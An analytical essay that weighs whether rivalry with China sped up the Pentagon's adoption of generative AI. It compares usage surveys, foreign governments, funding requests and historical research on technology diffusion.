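The Pentagon adopted generative AI faster than cloud computing, but probably not five times faster. Parts of the department used commercial clouds long before 2022, and moving an old payroll system to a new cloud is much harder than opening a website. The chatbots also run on clouds that the department had spent years learning to approve. Staff would have waited longer for Gemini if the department had first needed to create the Impact Levels.

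Rivalry doesn't explain very well why the government adopted chatbots faster than the cloud. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2018 already put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism, yet the department needed almost five more years to settle its cloud contracts. Supporters of the rivalry view can answer that a lawsuit caused much of that delay, and that officials have become more worried about China since. But chatbots that work in a web browser are easier to adopt than the cloud, and civilian agencies also moved faster on them. Four years passed before the White House even told those agencies to prefer the cloud, whereas they could buy three leading chatbots at nominal prices less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

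### Pentagon staff and other American workers

Pentagon staff seem to use AI about as much as people in ordinary jobs, although they should by now use it more if rivalry speeds up adoption. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports AI use among US employees in August 2026, a month before James Mazol's latest Pentagon figures. The US Census Bureau asked workers a similar question in March, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026).

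| Group | Any use | Daily or nearly daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon personnel, September 2026 | 49% to 57% | 14% to 17% |
| US employees, August 2026 (Gallup) | 53% | 16% |
| US workers, March 2026 (Route Fifty) | 55% | About 13% |

The Pentagon's figures are ranges because there are two published estimates of its workforce. The 13% is calculated from the 55% of workers who had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks and the 24% of those users who had used it every day in the previous week.

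The groups are not quite comparable, because the Pentagon counts anyone who has ever used GenAI.mil, while Gallup's 53% covers people who say they use AI at least a few times a year. The mix of jobs also matters. Gallup found daily use of 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but only 8% to 17% in the other seven industries it tracks. A rate of 14% to 17% is respectable for an organization with so many mechanics and infantry soldiers.

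Supporters of the rivalry view could say that the Pentagon started late and caught up quickly, matching the average employer in nine months. Emil Michael also described the department as catching up. But a late start makes rapid growth easier, because people who already use a chatbot at home need little persuading to use one at work.

Some comparisons make the Pentagon look far ahead of the private sector because they compare the share of its employees using AI with the share of firms using it. Rogelberg put the share of Pentagon employees using AI at about 43% in June, and noted that only 19.5% of companies were using it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a similar range for companies, 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. These surveys count each firm equally, whether it has five employees or 100,000. *The Microstructure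 of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by their number of employees. The Pentagon's 43% is about twice the share of firms using AI, but somewhat below the 55% of workers who use it.

The Census Bureau's business survey can't supply a comparison from before and after GenAI.mil opened either, because the bureau changed its question about AI a month earlier, in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it began asking whether they used AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The broader question would count a factory that uses a chatbot only for its accounts, so any jump in reported use at that point would be partly due to the new wording.

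Civilian agencies would be a better comparison than private firms because they buy under similar rules, but they don't publish counts of regular users. One of them, Health and Human Services, gave all its staff ChatGPT in September 2025, three months before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil and almost a year before it added ChatGPT to the site. However, the Pentagon handles more secrets, and GenAI.mil gives staff a higher level of security than many civilian offices need.

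Some evidence supports the other side. In a 2024 survey of government leaders and managers by the consulting firm EY, people in defense agencies reported more regular use of AI, more training and more permission to use it than other respondents did. That fits the prediction that armed forces adopt AI first, but the Pentagon's long history with AI could also explain it. The survey came before GenAI.mil and the second Trump administration, so it can't support claims about either.

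### Governments outside the rivalry

Singapore's government cannot compete with China for military dominance, but it seems to be ahead of the Pentagon in adopting AI. It built a chatbot for public officers, Pair, which had 55,000 users in late 2024, half of them active, according to GovInsider's *Government’s role important to ensure use of AI for public good*. The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) reports that more than half of the country's 150,000 officers used Pair regularly by June 2026. The active share of officers therefore rose from about 18% to more than 50% in about 18 months.

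"Regularly" could mean once a week, so the 50% is not directly comparable with the Pentagon's 14% to 17%. But Singapore would still be ahead of the 32% of American employees who use AI at least a few times a week. AI habits formed at home may explain much of the difference. The Nation's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* (2026) reports Microsoft figures for 2025 showing that 60.9% of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States, which ranked 24th.

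Britain also began testing generative AI in government a year before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. The Government Digital Service's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025) covers a trial in which 20,000 government employees used Microsoft's Copilot from the end of September to the end of December 2024. NIPRGPT, however, had already reached more people than the British trial did.

In the 2025 survey of the British civil service, 27% of staff said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. The US Census Bureau's March figures imply a share of roughly 23% among American workers. British use is uneven. Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* reports 22% at the tax authority and the benefits department, and 6.5% at the Scottish courts service.

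Japan is a harder case for the view that rivalry speeds adoption. It is a US ally, lies much closer to China and has more to fear from it than Singapore or Britain, so if the view is right, its government should have adopted AI quickly. About 90% of Japanese government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, according to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026), but that figure counts an agency even if only one small office used it. The government began giving its own AI tool to about 100,000 staff across its ministries only on 29 May 2026, according to the Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI” Targeting 180,000 Employees*. That was three and a half years after ChatGPT's release and almost six months after GenAI.mil opened.

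The stated reason was also domestic. In *Government AI GENAI Official Logo Released*, the Digital Agency justified the project by citing labor shortages caused by low birth rates and an aging population. The situation at Japan's defense ministry might be different, since these figures come from the civilian side of government.

Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, which Google sponsored, uses the same survey questions in ten countries to rank them by how public servants experience AI, including their training, permission and access to tools. It classes Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India as "advanced" adopters, the United States and Britain as "uneven", and Japan as "cautious". Singapore scored 58 out of 100, Britain 47, the United States 45 and Japan 43, according to Public First's British fact sheet, *Public Sector AI Adoption*.

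The two-point gap between Britain and the United States is not meaningful in a survey this small. Public First's *Methodology* reports about 300 respondents per country, more than half from local or regional government. The index also measures attitudes as much as use, and it does not include China. Still, if rivalry had strongly affected American public servants, the United States should have ranked above the middle of the list.

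Supporters of the rivalry view can reasonably reply that these comparisons may miss part of the effect. Singapore, Britain and Japan mostly use American models, and if fear of China helped to produce those models sooner, every government that buys them has benefited.

### A worked comparison

Economists often estimate a policy's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a group that the policy affected and subtract the change in a similar group that was unaffected. The second change serves as an estimate of how much the first group would have changed without the policy.

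Gallup's surveys provide figures for a simple comparison between public-sector workers, treated as the group exposed to rivalry, and private-sector workers. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* gives the public-sector figures and the later private-sector figure. WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* gives the earlier private-sector figure.

| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | First half of 2024 | Late 2025 | Change |
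|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector | 28% | 43% | +15 points |
| Private sector | 26% | 41% | +15 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 0 points |

Taken at face value, rivalry added nothing. Public employees took up AI exactly as fast as private ones.

The result is fragile because most American public employees work for states, cities and school districts, and a high school teacher is hardly more exposed to rivalry with China than a bank clerk. The later survey also ran in the last quarter of 2025, and GenAI.mil was at most three weeks old when that quarter ended. The method would therefore have missed even a large effect on the Pentagon.

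The calculation can also use figures for the Pentagon itself, but these measure near-daily use, while the figures for all US employees measure daily use. Almost nobody at the Pentagon had an approved chatbot in mid-2023. If near-daily use was zero then, it had risen by about 17 percentage points by September 2026. Among all US employees, daily use rose from 4% in 2023, according to *AI at Work, Quantified*, to 16% in August 2026, a gain of 12 points. Rivalry would then seem to have added about five points.

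But Mazol's phrase, "pretty much every day", may be closer to Gallup's broader category of people who use AI at least a few times a week. That share rose 21 points, from 11% to 32%, so the same calculation gives minus four points, which would suggest that rivalry slowed the Pentagon down. Using Michael's larger estimate of the workforce lowers both results by about three points. The estimate's sign depends on how "every day" is defined, so it doesn't support a firm conclusion.

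Public employees kept pace with employees overall in occasional AI use but fell behind in frequent use. Frequent use in the public sector rose from 10% in 2023 to 21% in late 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. Among all employees, it rose from 11% to 28% by February 2026, though the later date exaggerates the gap.

Each calculation has only two groups, so anything else that affected one of them looks like an effect of rivalry. The Pentagon had a war, new leaders and a staff shortage in the same period. A study of 50 armies, some with a powerful rival and some without, could average out such other influences.

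Rivalry may also have affected the comparison group, private-sector workers. If fear of China led the US government to help AI companies build data centers, or made investors more willing to finance them, those workers got better tools as a result. Even if rivalry had raised AI use by five points in both groups, subtracting one group's change from the other's would give zero.

Direct government spending probably accounts for little of any shortening of the timelines. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put in $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rivalry's effect on investors' expectations or on power plant permits is much harder to estimate.

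### What else changed at the same time

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. Faster adoption after that date could reflect fear of a Chinese breakthrough, the new administration or, in China, access to a free and capable model. The first two explanations are impossible to separate by date, but other possible causes are easier to tell apart.

| Possible cause | Date | What followed |
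|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | 20 January 2025 | Chinese cities install it within weeks; the Pentagon makes four awards in June and July |
| Change of administration | 20 January 2025 | New White House rules on AI use and purchasing in April |
| Cheap chatbot deals | August 2025 | Health and Human Services gives all staff ChatGPT in September |
| Break with Anthropic | 27 February 2026 | Agreements with eight suppliers for classified networks on 1 May |
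| War with Iran | 28 February 2026 | The number of Maven users doubles between January and September |

In China, the timing suggests that the availability of a good free chatbot sped up adoption more than the rivalry did. Local governments had been under the same national plans and American chip restrictions for years, but dozens of them installed the chatbot within weeks of it becoming available.

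The US response to DeepSeek is harder to see. The 2025 awards came five months after the scare, which would be quick for the Pentagon, so they could have been a reaction. But in October 2024 Biden had already ordered national security agencies to speed up their AI purchases, and officials may have been carrying out plans made before R1. If DeepSeek had caused real alarm about adoption, the order to launch a department-wide chatbot might have come in the spring of 2025 rather than that October.

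Public employees' use of AI did not accelerate noticeably after January 2025 either. In Gallup's surveys, it rose 11 points in the year to the second quarter of 2024, then 15 points over the next year and a half, or about 10 a year. The rise stayed steady through a change of president, the DeepSeek scare and new White House rules, which suggests that none of them much affected how quickly the average public employee took up AI. The pattern fits better with people gradually picking up a useful tool. Federal staff are a small share of public employees, so their use could have jumped without noticeably changing the total.

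Makridis offers two explanations for the rise. Generative AI is cheap and easy to use without technical support, and he thinks that before the April 2025 memo, many federal projects put risk management ahead of experimentation. If the second explanation is right, the new administration deserves some credit, but the memo never applied to most of the public employees Gallup surveyed.

The Anthropic dispute seems to explain the faster classified approvals of 2026 better than rivalry with China does. The Pentagon had described China as an urgent threat for years while approvals took 18 months or more. Suppliers reported the improvement just after the department decided to remove the only frontier model in its classified work, as American forces began bombing Iran. Reuters also reported that the military had shown more interest in AI startups since the dispute. The war gave the military an immediate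 reason to avoid going a few months without a replacement, which weakens a possible argument for the rivalry view, that a military without a strong rival would have accepted the gap.

### Money and waived rules

The China argument could also have changed particular decisions, so that officials received money they would not otherwise have received, or rules were removed that would otherwise have stayed. Such decisions leave written records, so checking them is potentially the best of the tests.

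Funding has changed the most. The Next Web compares the $54.6 billion requested for autonomous warfare in fiscal 2027 with $13.4 billion for all AI and autonomy the year before. A general wish for a larger military would not explain why one group's funding should grow so much faster than the rest of the defense budget, so something must have persuaded officials that autonomous weapons in particular were urgent.

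Rivalry with China may have shortened the timelines, since the Pentagon had already tried to offset China's advantage in numbers with cheap drones through Replicator. The war in Ukraine may also have shortened them, because it showed how many drones a modern army can use up. Probably both mattered, and their effects are hard to separate. Together, the war in Ukraine and the expectation of one over Taiwan give an official a stronger case for moving quickly than either does alone.

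Michael publicly cited China in arguing for AI Arsenal, the request for nearly $30 billion for computing power. He also gave a technical reason, telling an audience in June that the Pentagon can't simply rent capacity from commercial providers because secret work has to run on special clouds with no connection to other systems, DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon would have needed such clouds even without a Chinese rival, though perhaps fewer of them. Both sums are still requests, so they are evidence of what officials wanted but not yet of faster adoption.

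There is less evidence that rivalry shortened timelines by loosening rules. A convincing example would include a rule that had blocked an AI tool, a waiver that cited China, and a similar tool that was still waiting because no one had made the China argument for it. The Barrier Removal Board was supposed to grant waivers every month, but there seems to be no public list of them. Michael said he had pushed past unclear rules to launch GenAI.mil, but he may have clarified them rather than waived them. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley said the path from a call for proposals to security approval could still take up to 18 months.

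Civilian agencies also loosened some of their rules in 2025, and officials defended the changes mainly as a way to cut bureaucracy and improve services. If that argument was enough to change the rules at civilian agencies, it might have been enough at the Pentagon too.

Rivalry with China does not always decide US policy. In the month that GenAI.mil opened, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip. An administration that put the race above everything else would probably not have allowed this, although the administration's supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology.

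### Whether rivalry works through leaders

Treating the change of administration and rivalry as competing explanations may be a mistake. If Hegseth and Michael issued their orders partly out of fear of China, then rivalry had its effect through the new leaders. A researcher who subtracts everything those leaders did would also subtract the effect of rivalry. This is the best reply that supporters of the rivalry view have, and there is historical evidence for it.

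Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* studied the spread of 20 technologies, such as railroads, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. It compared the speed of adoption with an index of how concentrated power was among states, based on population, cities, armed forces, military spending, steel and energy. Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A drop of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use from 4.26% to 5.6%.

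Their explanation starts from the fact that new technology has opponents. In their model, a government chooses how strongly to support a technology, on a scale *s* from 0 to 1. Established firms lose from it, consumers gain, and everyone suffers if the country loses a dispute with another state. The government ends up choosing the *s* that makes this sum as large as possible:

3*V*(*s*, τ) + *F*(*s*) + *C*(*s*)

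*F* is the policy's value to firms, which falls as support rises, and *C* is its value to consumers, which rises with support. *V* is the expected result of disputes abroad, and it counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all care about it. τ measures how competitive the world is, and it rises when disputes are more likely and when states are more equal in power. As τ rises, each extra bit of support improves *V* more, so the government overrides the firms more often. A Pentagon office that prefers to delay approval is in a similar position to the firms.

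Milner and Solstad illustrate this with Sweden's railroads. The Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railroads for more than 25 years, but approved it soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Supporters compared railroads to fortifications. Politicians had known about the military value of railroads for some time, so the change was in the threat rather than in the technology's usefulness. The effect of rivalry is harder to isolate for AI, because the products improved a great deal while the rivalry was intensifying.

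Applying these findings to GenAI.mil is risky. Milner and Solstad measured how much whole countries used a technology, not how soon government offices did. They set out to explain worldwide waves of adoption, and say they are not explaining why some countries adopt faster than others. Their result also links faster adoption to power being spread among many states, and they describe the Cold War, with its two superpowers, as a time when power was very concentrated. Their finding might therefore predict slower adoption if the contest between the United States and China resembles the Cold War, but it predicts faster adoption if China's rise is ending a period of American dominance.

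The study weakens the comparisons with other governments. If a more competitive world pushes every country to adopt technology, that pressure affects Singapore and Japan too, and their progress is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

Leaders probably also affect how much people in an organization use AI. Makridis finds that in public organizations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers strongly support it use it frequently, compared with 37% where support is low. The gap is larger in private companies, at 80% against 44%. Managers may be more supportive in offices where AI is useful anyway, so their support probably doesn't cause the whole gap. But an order from Hegseth could plausibly have raised AI use at the Pentagon by a lot if it made thousands of reluctant managers supportive.

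Those who think organizations set the pace can accept this and still doubt that much has changed. Gallup found in May 2026 that 65% of employees in organizations with AI thought it had made them more productive, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization worked. By this argument, a determined leader can give staff a chatbot sooner, and rivalry may make the leader determined, but redesigning a headquarters around the chatbot takes longer. Hegseth's orders set few deadlines for such redesign.

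Those who credit other causes reply that leaders without a rival give much the same orders. According to the Digital Agency, Japan's plan calls for senior officials and managers to take the lead in using AI, with the stated aim of improving work. Route Fifty reports that the city government of Louisville, Kentucky, looks for employees who are interested in AI, trains them and makes them leaders in their own departments. In words that would also fit a Pentagon memo, the city's chief AI officer, Pamela McKnight, said in a discussion with government and industry officials that there had to be an understanding that "business will be done differently now".
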